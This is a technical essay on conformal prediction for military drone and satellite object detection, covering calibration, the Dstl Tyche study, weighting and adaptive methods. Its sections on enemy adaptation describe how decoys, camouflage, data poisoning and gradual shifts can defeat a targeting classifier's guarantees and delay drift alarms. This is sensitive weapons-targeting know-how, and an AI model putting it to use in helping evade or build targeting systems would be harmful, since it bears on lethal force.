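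One loss for the filter is 1 if there are fewer boxes than true objects and 0 otherwise. Another is the shortfall as a fraction of the true objects. Neither loss depends on where the boxes are, so three false boxes can offset three missed vehicles. The location step must then enlarge the boxes to cover the missed vehicles. This preserves the guarantee but may produce boxes nearly as large as the image.

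The location loss can be the share of objects that do not fit entirely inside their widened boxes, or the average share of each object's area left outside. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared covering whole boxes with covering most of their pixels for railway signals. The pixel version needs smaller margins but allows the edge of an object to stick out, which some uses cannot accept. For example, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal boxes to runways in aerial images, where a landing system needs the whole runway.

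The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's width and height. Adding five pixels on every side increases the area of a 60 by 30 pixel box by 56%, but makes a 12 by 6 box almost five times as large. Adding 10% of the width and height on each side increases the area of both by 44%, so a proportional margin makes more sense for a drone that sees vehicles at many ranges.

### Matching boxes to true objects

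The losses depend on which box the developers compare with which object. Andéol and colleagues match each true object to its nearest box, and several objects may share one box. They tried four definitions of "nearest". The first is the margin the box would need to cover the object. If the object extends 4 pixels past the box's left edge, 3 past its right edge and nowhere else, the distance is 4. The second is 1 minus the box's score for the object's true class. The third is a weighted mixture of the first two, and the fourth is based on generalised overlap, a common measure in detection research.

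The tests used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, half for calibration and half for testing, with a transformer-based detector called DETR and a large YOLOv8 model. With DETR and a joint target of 10%, the best results for each matching rule were:

| Matching rule | Boxes per image | Side length relative to original box | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin needed | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
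| Class score | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalised overlap | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Matching by location alone gave tight boxes but label sets containing more than half of COCO's 80 classes, while matching by class alone gave small label sets but loose boxes. Only the mixture of the two is usable if an operator needs both tight boxes and small label sets, and even its label sets are long. Relaxing the joint target to 20% cut the mixture's average label set from 8.7 labels to 0.9, counting empty sets, and reduced its boxes from 1.40 to 1.04 times their original side length. A programme should therefore try several targets before writing one into a requirement.

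The results also depend on the detector. At the 20% target, the filter loss based on the shortfall kept 14.4 boxes per image with DETR and 10.1 with YOLOv8, but YOLOv8's boxes had to grow to 2.56 times their original side length in its best configuration, while DETR's hardly grew.

The measured losses were at or very near their targets, as the theory predicts. The location and label losses can rise as the filter lets in more boxes, because matching may pick a new box that is nearer by the chosen distance but has a higher loss. Andéol and colleagues correct for this by using the worst-case version of each loss. The same correction generally failed for false positives because the worst-case loss was too high at every setting, so their method limits misses but not false alarms. They mention a medical detector for which other researchers controlled both by multiple testing, which allows several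 cut-offs to be examined but requires stronger evidence for each.

### Joint sets for class and box

Many conformal methods for boxes start from objects the detector has found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that whether the guarantee covers objects the detector misses depends on which quantity is calibrated. The sequential method's guarantee covers them. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) calibrates on predicted boxes, so its guarantee appears to cover only the location and class of detected objects.

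The approach is attractive for small devices because it needs only one pass of EfficientDet-d0, a compact detector. The network learns to predict a spread σ for each of a box's four coordinates. The interval for a coordinate is the predicted value plus or minus q × σ, where q comes from calibration, so difficult boxes get wider intervals.

The error level α in the tables applies to each coordinate. A box fails if any of its four coordinates fails, so α = 0.1 guarantees only 60% coverage of the whole box. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, measured whole-box coverage was 72% with the learned spread and 75% with fixed margins. But the widened boxes overlapped the true ones better with the learned spread, sharing 80.4% of the combined area instead of 75.0%. A buyer who wants 90% of boxes to contain their objects should ask for α = 0.025 per coordinate.

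To account for labels, the method first builds a prediction set with RAPS at a 99% target, which gave 1.77 labels on average, then uses the largest margin needed by any class in the set. With α = 0.05 per coordinate, 88% of boxes contained their objects, and the overlap was 70.2% with the learned spread and 59.0% with fixed margins. The stated joint guarantee of 79.2% is the product of the 99% label target and the 80% box target, which assumes that class and box errors are not negatively correlated. Adding the error rates instead gives 79.0% without that assumption, so there is little reason to rely on it.

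This joint version was tested only on KITTI, where the detector's labels were over 99% accurate. A detector that often confuses trucks with buses would produce larger label sets and therefore larger boxes.

### The UK defence study

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tested these ideas on the kind of images and network that a small satellite might use. Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024), in *The Uncertain Object*, set out to guarantee both the percentage of objects missed and the share of boxes that contain their objects.

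Their motivation was Tyche, a 150 kg satellite that UK Space Command launched on 16 August 2024. According to Dstl's *space programme* page, Tyche is the command's first satellite and can take daytime images and video, and Dstl provided technical assurance. Tyche can process images in orbit but has limited bandwidth to the ground, so an onboard detector could select what to send.

The conference slides *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (2024) describe two object detectors, each trained on a different data source. Both use YOLOv5 nano because it needs less processing than larger versions and suits lightweight satellites. One was trained on multispectral imagery from the Vision-1 satellite, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres, so a 10-metre lorry would be about three pixels long. The other was trained on a public set of drone images of floating objects.

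Copley and colleagues assumed that YOLO's thousands of raw boxes included every object of interest, and used conformal risk control to choose which boxes to keep. They tried two scores: the network's score for the presence of any object, and that score multiplied by the highest class probability. For each, they considered two losses, miscoverage and the false-negative rate (the share of true objects missed). They also recorded a "detection multiple", presumably the ratio of reported boxes to true objects.

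| Images | Error levels tried |
|---|---|
| Vision-1 satellite | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Drone, floating objects | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

Even the strictest satellite setting allows the detector to miss 30% of objects on average, probably because some true objects had scores close to zero in both models. A filter has to let in almost everything to keep them, and the number of false boxes rises steeply. Copley and colleagues note that misses are generally the most serious error in intelligence work, but that too many false alarms frustrate the analyst. The two models' scores were also distributed very differently, so a threshold from one would be of no use for the other.

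For location, the method enlarges the boxes so that each has a stated chance of containing its object. In an example on Vision-1 images with an error level of 0.2, many boxes hardly changed size, but a poor predictor could affect box size significantly. Smaller error levels generally gave larger boxes. This second guarantee applies only to detected objects, so it does not make up for missed ones. If a satellite detects 70% of objects and 80% of their boxes contain the whole object, only 56% of all objects are fully inside a box.

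They conclude that conformal methods are a lightweight way to choose YOLO's settings and could form part of the checks before a model enters operational use. That seems right for the filter, since the calculation runs on the ground and adds no computation to the forward pass. The high error levels suggest that a better detector or sharper images would help the satellite more than further calibration.

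### The price of a low miss rate

On the drone, each box needs a 12 ms pass through the classifier, so 26 boxes would take 312 ms, but the software has only 33 ms per frame. The software could keep only the two most confident boxes, but a cap added after calibration discards vehicles that were counted as found during calibration, so the guarantee no longer applies. The developers therefore have to apply the cap during calibration too, and there may then be no threshold that meets a 10% target on frames with three or more vehicles.

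If the software crops images from the enlarged boxes, each vehicle fills less of the 224 by 224 image than it did in the classifier's calibration set, which changes the softmax scores. Developers should either crop from the original boxes or recalibrate the classifier on crops from the enlarged ones. For a weapon, a larger box also makes the aim point less certain, even though it is more likely to contain the whole target.

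A detector can also meet a 10% limit on average loss per frame while missing most of the vehicles. Suppose it finds the only vehicle in each of nine frames but misses all 20 vehicles in the tenth. Its average loss is 10%, but it has missed 20 of 29 vehicles, or 69%. Empty frames weaken the limit further because Andéol and colleagues give them a loss of zero. If 80% of the calibration frames are empty, the detector can miss an average of half the vehicles in each remaining frame and still meet the limit. The drone's developers should calibrate on frames that contain vehicles and report false alarms on empty frames separately.

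They could instead count each vehicle as one example, which would give the convoy its proper weight. This assumes that vehicles in the same image are independent, but those in a convoy share the same dust, light and viewing angle. The guarantee is also an average, so a detector that misses every vehicle under a camouflage net can meet a 10% target if those vehicles are no more than 10% of the total and it finds all the others. A separate threshold for netted vehicles would help only if the drone could detect the net.

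## How enemy adaptation breaks the coverage guarantee

The 90% guarantee depends on the assumption that the score of a new crop's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the sorted list. If an enemy knows or guesses what confuses the drone and chooses what it sees accordingly, the low positions become more likely. The assumption is then false, and the proof no longer guarantees 90% coverage.

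An enemy can lower coverage just by choosing among images that all come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose a tank crew can park in any of ten places, and the prediction set for a crop from each place has a 10% chance of omitting "tank". If the crew somehow knew the classifier's score for "tank" at each place and picked the place with the lowest, the set would contain "tank" only if it did so for all ten places. With independent scores, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Even a choice between two places would lower coverage to 81%.

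An enemy can also adapt without knowing anything about the classifier. Suppose the classifier's prediction sets have 95% coverage on the 90% of enemy tanks with one paint pattern and 45% coverage on the rest, which have another, so overall coverage is 90%. In each round of fighting, the enemy loses half of the tanks whose prediction sets contain the right label and none of the others. After five rounds, 44% of the surviving tanks have the second pattern, and coverage has fallen to 73%.

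### What each kind of change does

The mildest change is in the mix of targets. If the prediction sets contain the right label for 50% of fuel trucks and 92% of other vehicles, coverage falls to 71% for a convoy that is half fuel trucks. Overall coverage can't fall below that of the worst class, and the separate class thresholds described earlier remove most of the problem. The average set size moves towards what is normal for the classes that have become common.

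Changes in appearance have no such floor. A camouflage net might produce an empty set, as heavy blur might, which at least shows that something is wrong. But the classifier might instead give "bus" a score of 0.85 and "tank" 0.05. The set then contains only "bus" and is the same size as a confident correct answer.

Decoys, like the combine harvester, have no true label on the list, so their coverage is zero at any threshold. Russia uses cheap inflatable tanks, aircraft and air defence systems, some from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russia also places mannequins in trenches. Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (2026) describes deception as an emerging primary task for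 the US Army's uncrewed platforms.

How well decoys work against classifiers is less clear. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. These decoys carry a lens that makes them look like armed Shaheds on radar. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, describes the effect on automated classifiers as proposed rather than observed, and expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake. The drone's developers could therefore add "decoy" as a ninth class, but this would help only with decoys similar to those they have photographed.

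Engineered image changes adjust pixel values slightly to lower the score of the true label. Coverage can collapse even though a person sees no difference. The sets may grow, become empty or contain one wrong label, depending on how the attack changes the other labels' scores. An enemy who cannot reach the drone's software cannot edit the pixels in the drone's images, so the closest physical equivalents are objects placed on the vehicle, such as the radar reflectors that Ye and colleagues studied.

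Corrupted calibration data weaken the coverage guarantee before the drone takes off. If someone alters 50 of the 100 lowest-scoring images so that they score highly, the threshold rises from the 100th smallest score to what was the 150th, and average coverage falls to 85%. In general, altering k images can lower average coverage by at most k/1,001. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) analyses such attacks.

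The opposite attack makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. Putting false labels on 100 well-recognised calibration images could push their scores close to zero and lower the threshold so far that most sets would list nearly every class. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) therefore requires that an attacker cannot remove labels from a set and, separately, that an attacker cannot add them. Poisoned training data are harder to notice, because they leave the calibration and test images exchangeable. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can use such data to distort the sets for chosen objects while trying to keep overall coverage intact.

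### What the average hides

Suppose the enemy alters 20% of the vehicles the drone encounters, and coverage on those is 30%. Overall coverage is then

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Out of 1,000 encounters, the prediction sets omit the right label for 80 of the 800 ordinary vehicles and 140 of the 200 altered ones, so overall coverage is 78%. An operator who hears only "78%" may wrongly assume that the drone has become slightly less reliable on every vehicle. If the altered objects are decoys whose true label is missing from the classifier's list, coverage is 72%.

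The altered vehicles are probably the ones that matter most, since an enemy with few nets will put them on the equipment it most wants to keep. If it hides 5% of its vehicles so well that their prediction sets never contain the correct class, overall coverage only falls from 90% to 85.5%. A test on 100 images could easily show coverage that low by chance when true coverage is 90%.

Greater caution with ordinary vehicles cannot make up the difference. If coverage on the altered 20% stays at 30%, total coverage cannot exceed 86%, even with perfect coverage on the rest.

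### Bounding the loss by a distance

The loss of coverage has a limit if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the new example comes from another at distance d, then

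coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

In the example above, 80% of encounters are unchanged, so d is at most 0.2 and coverage is at least 70%. Both 78% and 72% satisfy this bound.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that needs no assumption about how the examples are related. Let Z be the calibration examples followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new example and calibration example i swapped. Then

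coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(R(Z), R(Z¹)) + … + d(R(Z), R(Zⁿ))] / (n + 1)

where R gives the list of scores and d is the total variation distance. Coverage suffers only to the extent that swapping the new example with an old one would be noticeable in the scores. For independent examples, each term is at most 2d − d², where d is now the distance between the distributions of the two examples. With d = 0.2 this is 0.36, so the bound promises only 54% for the drone, which is weaker than the simple version.

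The swap bound is more useful when every example differs slightly from the next. In one case from Barber and colleagues, the chance of a positive label alternates between 49% and 51%. A long sequence like this is easy to tell from any exchangeable one, so comparing whole sequences gives a distance near 1 and no useful guarantee. The swap bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

The bound compares scores rather than images. New paint could change every image of a tank and put the image distance near 1, but if the network mostly ignores colour, the scores hardly change and coverage holds.

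Coverage can drop considerably even without an enemy. Barber and colleagues tested 90% prediction intervals on two and a half years of Australian electricity data and measured 85.2% coverage. Coverage was 89.9% after they shuffled the data into random order, which restores exchangeability. Intervals built from counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the US Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 contained the true value for only 74% of the other counties. Weighting the calibration data can recover much of the coverage lost in cases like these.

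### Why an enemy leaves no distance to use

Either bound becomes a guarantee only if the programme supplies a value for d. This may be reasonable for weather, because several past winters show how far snow moves the scores. Past fighting is much less useful for predicting an enemy's next change, because the enemy chooses d after seeing how the drone behaves. A requirement can correctly state that the guarantee is "valid for shifts up to 0.05", but the enemy can still cause a larger shift.

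A deliberate shift can also reduce coverage more than an accidental one of the same size. Much of an accidental shift changes scores that stay well above the threshold, which has no effect on coverage. An enemy can try to concentrate the whole shift on vehicles whose prediction sets would otherwise include the correct class.

Estimating d from field data is not much help either, because it takes labelled images of altered vehicles, and a programme that has those can measure coverage on them directly. Both the estimate and the measurement go out of date when the enemy changes its methods again. Barber and colleagues note that if new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Certified defences add one by assuming a limit on how much the enemy can change each image.

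### Calibrating on attacked images

If the developers can predict an attack, they can include it in the calibration set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025), accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied a standard attack to every calibration image before setting the threshold. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The study then tested two types of network on four sets of small images, with attacks both weaker and stronger than the one used in calibration.

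For a fixed attack on the test images, coverage rose as the calibration attack got stronger. When the two attacks are equally strong, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee applies. With a 90% target, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of nearby strengths, and the prediction sets hardly changed in size. In theory, a stronger calibration attack should shift this range without widening it, but in the experiments the range also widened. Networks trained on attacked images gave much smaller sets than those trained only on clean images.

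For the drone, this would mean photographing some of the calibration vehicles under nets. That is sensible preparation for known nets, but the study gives little reason to expect protection against unknown ones, because Qian and Xing used the same kind of attack in calibration and testing, and only its strength was uncertain. An enemy can switch to a different kind. Preparing for a strong attack also makes the threshold more cautious than necessary when no attack comes, so the sets are larger.

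### How many new labels it takes

The drone may bring back thousands of images from the new conditions, but nobody has labelled them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such images cannot replace labels when the shift is unrestricted. The proof compares two situations that produce the same images. Suppose the nets hide tanks in one and fuel trucks in the other. A method without labels has to produce the same prediction sets in both, however many images it has. To give every class its coverage in both situations, it must list "tank" and "fuel truck" often enough on netted vehicles, which makes the sets larger than necessary in at least one of them.

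The remedy is an audit, in which the programme labels some of the new images and sets a fresh threshold for each class. For K classes and a tolerance ε on the thresholds, the total number of labels needed grows in proportion to

K × log K / ε²

Han and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, at a fixed confidence level and with the number of labels per class fixed in advance. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as many labels.

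The procedure also needs a minimum number of labeled images per class. With fewer, the threshold for a class would have to admit every image. The minimum is 55 images per class, or 440 in total, for the drone's 8 classes at 90% coverage and 95% confidence in all the thresholds together. At 55, the threshold is the lowest of the 55 scores, so coverage averages about 98% and the sets are large. In a test with 60 types of human action, the minimum was 74 labels per class. The audited sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds fitted to the same number of labels when each class had 79 labels, and 2.3 times as large when each had 149.

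Rare classes require even more labelling. If fuel trucks are 5% of encounters, the programme has to label about 1,100 random encounters to get 55 fuel trucks. Someone also has to find out what was under each camouflage net, perhaps by inspecting the wreck, and the enemy may have changed its nets by then.

Han and colleagues also measured coverage under several shifts that involved no enemy. They targeted 90% coverage and set the separate thresholds using labelled images taken before the shift.

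| Shift | Overall coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Clean to corrupted images | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
| Human actions, different sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |

In the first row, overall coverage was well above target, but the sets omitted the correct label for four out of five images of one class. Separate thresholds nearly corrected this but made the sets larger, and they barely helped when the sensor changed. The old thresholds give no advance indication of which outcome to expect.

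This lower bound still allows methods that need no new labels if the programme knows what kind of shift has occurred, for example that only the mix of vehicles has changed. However, an enemy can cause more than one kind of shift.

### Betting against exchangeability

Software can monitor whether new crops still look exchangeable with the old ones. The most developed tests use conformal martingales, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes as a form of gambling. For each new crop, the software calculates a p-value, which here is the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the crops are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

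The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets that low p-values will be too common. One simple bet multiplies the capital after each crop by

1.5 − p

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. While the crops remain exchangeable, the p-values are evenly spread and the average factor is exactly 1, so the capital is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the software raises an alarm at 100 because a rise that large is good evidence of a change.

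If every new vehicle had a p-value of 0.05, the alarm would come after 13 crops, when the capital reached 125. An enemy who alters only some of its vehicles delays the alarm much longer. The table gives typical delays if altered crops have p-values of 0.05 and the rest have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smaller bet multiplies the capital by 1.25 − 0.5p.

| Share of vehicles altered | Crops before the alarm, larger bet | Crops before the alarm, smaller bet |
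|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 23 |
| 20% | About 120 | About 140 |
| 10% | Capital shrinks | About 430 |
| 5% | Capital shrinks | Almost no growth |

Even smaller bets can detect smaller shares of altered crops, but the delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the share. Detecting a 2% share takes about 9,500 crops even with the best bet of this form. Real delays would be longer, because altered crops join the pool of past scores and gradually look normal. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their tests, where the capital stopped growing.

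As in calibration, each crop has to show a different vehicle. Otherwise, a run of similar frames can set off the alarm even when the enemy has changed nothing. A delay of 120 crops therefore means observing 120 different vehicles, which may take many flights.

Choosing what to monitor is also difficult. The score of the true label is directly related to coverage, but the true label isn't available in flight. A score that needs no label, such as the distance to the nearest training image, can be computed on board. Vovk and colleagues compared both kinds on a dataset that switched from white to red wine. The median delay before an alarm was 29 wines with the distance score and between 55 and 720 with scores based on prediction errors. However, the distance score can also trigger an alarm after harmless changes, such as a new season that the network handles well.

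*Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) uses the network's features in a similar way and reports efficient detection of three standard attacks in image sequences. These attacks target classifiers, so the result does not show how well the test would work against an enemy who also tried to avoid the alarm.

The detection delay also depends on when the change happens. The test's capital tends to shrink while nothing changes, and the test has to recover those losses before it can detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the delay can grow in proportion to the quiet period. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of the quiet period, so 100,000 quiet crops would lead to a delay of at least about 9,000 crops. They shorten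 the delay by starting a new bet at every crop and combining the results. In a simulation, this cut the delay by a factor of about 350 after the longest quiet period.

With these restarts, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, divided by a measure of how different the new data are from the old. They proved that when the quiet period is long, no test with the same protection against false alarms can do better. This limits what monitoring can achieve against an enemy, who can always lengthen the delay for every test by making the new data differ less from the old.

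### Changes that set off no alarm

Some changes don't alter the monitored scores. If a decoy has the same features as a real tank, a test based on features produces ordinary p-values while every prediction set is wrong. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a test that uses the true values also misses a change. The data shifted so far that the old and new points formed two separate clusters, but the p-values stayed evenly spread and the test's capital declined. A smaller shift in a different direction raised the capital above 10²⁵⁵.

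The shifts that this test cannot detect leave the p-values for the true labels evenly spread, so coverage still holds, but only on average. Suppose the enemy alters 10% of its vehicles, cutting their coverage to 30%, and leaves the others in such plain view that their coverage rises to 96.7%. Overall coverage is still 90%, so a monitor that counts misses would not detect the change. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open the question of when an opponent who knows the score and the original data could design a shift that the test cannot detect.

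An alarm also doesn't identify the altered vehicles. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that a martingale tests whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before, while other conformal methods look for individual unusual items. The drone could use a martingale for the stream and the feature-density alarm described earlier for single crops.

Running several martingales on different scores makes evasion harder, since the enemy must then avoid disturbing any of them. With two martingales, each needs a threshold of 200 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%. In the example where every vehicle is altered, the higher threshold delays the alarm from the 13th crop to the 15th, which seems a small delay compared with the benefit of monitoring a second score.

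## Weighted, adaptive and online conformal prediction when conditions change

An alarm shows that conditions have changed, but the drone still needs a threshold that suits the new conditions. How developers can set it depends on what information they receive. Unlabelled images are the easiest to get, because the drone records them on every flight. Some methods also need labels for a sample of new images, and adaptive methods need to know after each prediction whether the prediction set contained the true label.

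### Reweighting the calibration images

Suppose 20 of the drone's 1,000 calibration images show snow, but 60% of crops in a new sector do. The snow images should then count for more when the developers set the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that coverage stays at or above its target if each calibration image x has the weight

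w(x) = density of x in the new conditions / density of x in the old conditions

If only the share of snow images has changed, each snow image has a weight of 60%/2% = 30, and every other image has a weight of 40%/98% = 0.41. The weights then become shares of a total that includes the new crop:

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)]

The threshold is the largest calibration score for which

p_new + (total share of calibration images with lower scores) ≤ α

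The rule counts the new crop's full share, p_new, because the crop's true label might have the lowest score of all. With equal weights, the rule gives the 100th smallest score, as before.

Unequal weights make the threshold less reliable, because a few images largely determine it. A common estimate of the effective number of images is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

which is 55 in the snow example. The standard deviation of coverage is then about 4 percentage points instead of 0.9.

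Large weights can also make the prediction sets useless. If p_new is greater than α, no score satisfies the rule and the drone has to list all 8 classes. With 20 snow images in the calibration set, p_new for a snow crop is 2.9%, which is below α. With only five, each would have a weight of 120 and p_new would be 10.7%, so the drone would list all 8 classes for every snow crop. With no snow images, the ratio would be infinite and the method could not be used.

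Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables and a 90% coverage target. Coverage on shifted data was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. To estimate the weights, they trained classifiers to tell old inputs from new ones. If a classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). One classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

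Infinite weights are a greater risk with images, because a slight difference in light or camera noise may be enough to separate old images from new ones perfectly. Where a simpler variable explains the change, as snow does here, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for that variable instead.

The method assumes that the probability of each class, given the image, has not changed. Decoys break this assumption, because an image that once would have shown a tank may now show an inflatable. The standard version also requires the new conditions to be independent of the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. An enemy who adapts to the drone's mistakes violates this requirement, because those mistakes depend on the threshold and therefore on the calibration images.

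When only the mix of vehicles changes, the weights depend on the class instead of the image. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give each calibration image the weight

w(y) = new share of class y / old share of class y

Each candidate label then has its own threshold, because its weight is included in the total. The new shares can be estimated without labelling the new crops. In a simplified case with only tanks and trucks, tanks were 20% of the calibration images, and the classifier labels 90% of tanks and 20% of trucks as "tank". If it labels 62% of new crops as "tank", the new share of tanks q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62, so q is 60%. Tank images therefore get a weight of 60/20 = 3 and truck images 40/80 = 0.5.

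The coverage guarantee is exact when the class shares are known, but Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it for estimated shares only in the limit of unlimited data. Tank decoys would also raise the 62% and distort every weight. With 8 classes, the separate class thresholds described earlier handle the same shift without estimating the shares, so they seem the better choice if each class has enough calibration images.

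If labelled images keep arriving, developers can simply give recent ones more weight. For weights fixed in advance, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives this version of the swap bound by Barber and colleagues:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ]

where pᵢ is the share of image i, with a weight of 1 for the new crop, and dᵢ measures how noticeable it would be to swap the two. Low weights on old images therefore reduce the loss. If each image has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the latest 100 carry 63% of the calibration weight, and the drone's 1,000 images are worth about 200. At 85% instead of 99%, the new crop's share would be 15% and every set would be full.

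### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every prediction instead of modelling the shift. The drone keeps a working error level α(t), which starts at 0.1, and uses the threshold for that level. Once it learns the true label, it updates the level:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a correct set raises it by 0.001. At a level of 0.05, the threshold would be the 50th smallest calibration score instead of the 100th, which would make the sets larger.

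The proof of long-run coverage is short. If the level falls below 0, the drone lists every class and cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, which keeps the level between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ[Tα − (err(1) + … + err(T))]

and therefore

average error − α = [α(1) − α(T+1)] / (γT)

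The limits on the level then give

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (γT)

For the drone, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01T). After 1,000 labelled cases, the average error is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, so coverage could be anywhere between 81% and 99%. After 10,000 cases, the average error is within 0.91 points of the target.

The bound holds however the images arise, even if an enemy chooses every vehicle after watching the drone's earlier answers. But it assumes that a set of all 8 classes always contains the right one, which is false for decoys. If 20% of the objects were decoys and the developers counted them as misses, average error could never fall below 20%. The level would keep dropping until the drone listed all 8 classes for every crop. The developers would have to leave decoys out of the feedback and report them separately, or add a label for objects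 outside the 8 classes.

In one test, Gibbs and Candès predicted vote totals for about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage with a fixed level fell well below 90% when the time zone changed, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. The adaptive method needs true outcomes to adjust its level. Election officials publish every county's result, usually within hours or days, but a drone over a battlefield rarely gets such complete feedback.

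### What a long-run average can hide

An enemy can exploit the rise in the level during easy periods. Suppose it leaves 400 vehicles in plain view and the drone's sets are correct for all of them. The level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the threshold becomes the 500th smallest score and the sets shrink. If the enemy then camouflages its vehicles, the drone's sets can be wrong for 60 of the next 100 before the level reaches zero. Average error over all 500 vehicles is 12%, close to the target, but if the last 100 passed within an hour, coverage for that hour was 40%.

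Average coverage can also match the target when the sets contain no information. A device that ignored the camera and, in every ten images, listed all 8 classes for nine and none for the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage. The adaptive method comes close to this if γ is very large. As γ grows, the bound shrinks towards 1/T, but at γ = 100 nearly every set would be full or empty. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow a shift. They also prove that coverage stays near the target at a typical step, but only under a model in which conditions change little from one step to the next.

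A requirement for an adaptive method should therefore limit the average set size and set a minimum coverage over a short period, such as any 100 consecutive vehicles. The theorem guarantees neither, so testers would have to measure both.

### Where labels come from in combat

Labels might come from an analyst who watches the video, a second sensor, or troops who inspect a wreck, and all of these take time. If labels arrive 500 vehicles late, the drone can miss all 500 before its level changes. The late updates then overcorrect. Each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so 500 misses take it to about −4.4, and the drone would list every class for more than 4,000 vehicles afterwards. Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem.

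Labels may also come mostly from easy cases. Suppose troops confirm all 400 vehicles on open roads, where coverage is 90%, but none of the 100 in woods, where coverage is 40%. Coverage is then 90% on the confirmed vehicles but 80% on all 500. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) shows this effect in a 20,000-step simulation. The adaptive method's coverage on recorded cases stayed almost exactly on target, but the coverage it would have had without selective recording fell further below target as the shift grew.

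That paper's correction divides each recorded miss by the probability of recording the case. If troops inspect a random 10% of the vehicles in the woods, each miss there counts as ten. This works only if the programme knows the probabilities and nothing unrecorded affects both which vehicles troops inspect and whether a miss occurs. The correction fails, for example, if troops avoid the best-defended positions and those positions also have the best camouflage. It also cannot account for misses in places nobody inspects.

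An enemy can also influence the feedback, for example by leaving burnt-out dummies that look like destroyed tanks from the air. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies errors of this kind, along with noise and faulty communication. The adaptive method holds the reported error near 10%, so if 5% of all sets are misses reported as correct, the true error is about 15%. False reports of misses push the true error below 10%. If they affect more than 10% of all vehicles, the level falls until every set contains every class.

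### Learning from partial feedback

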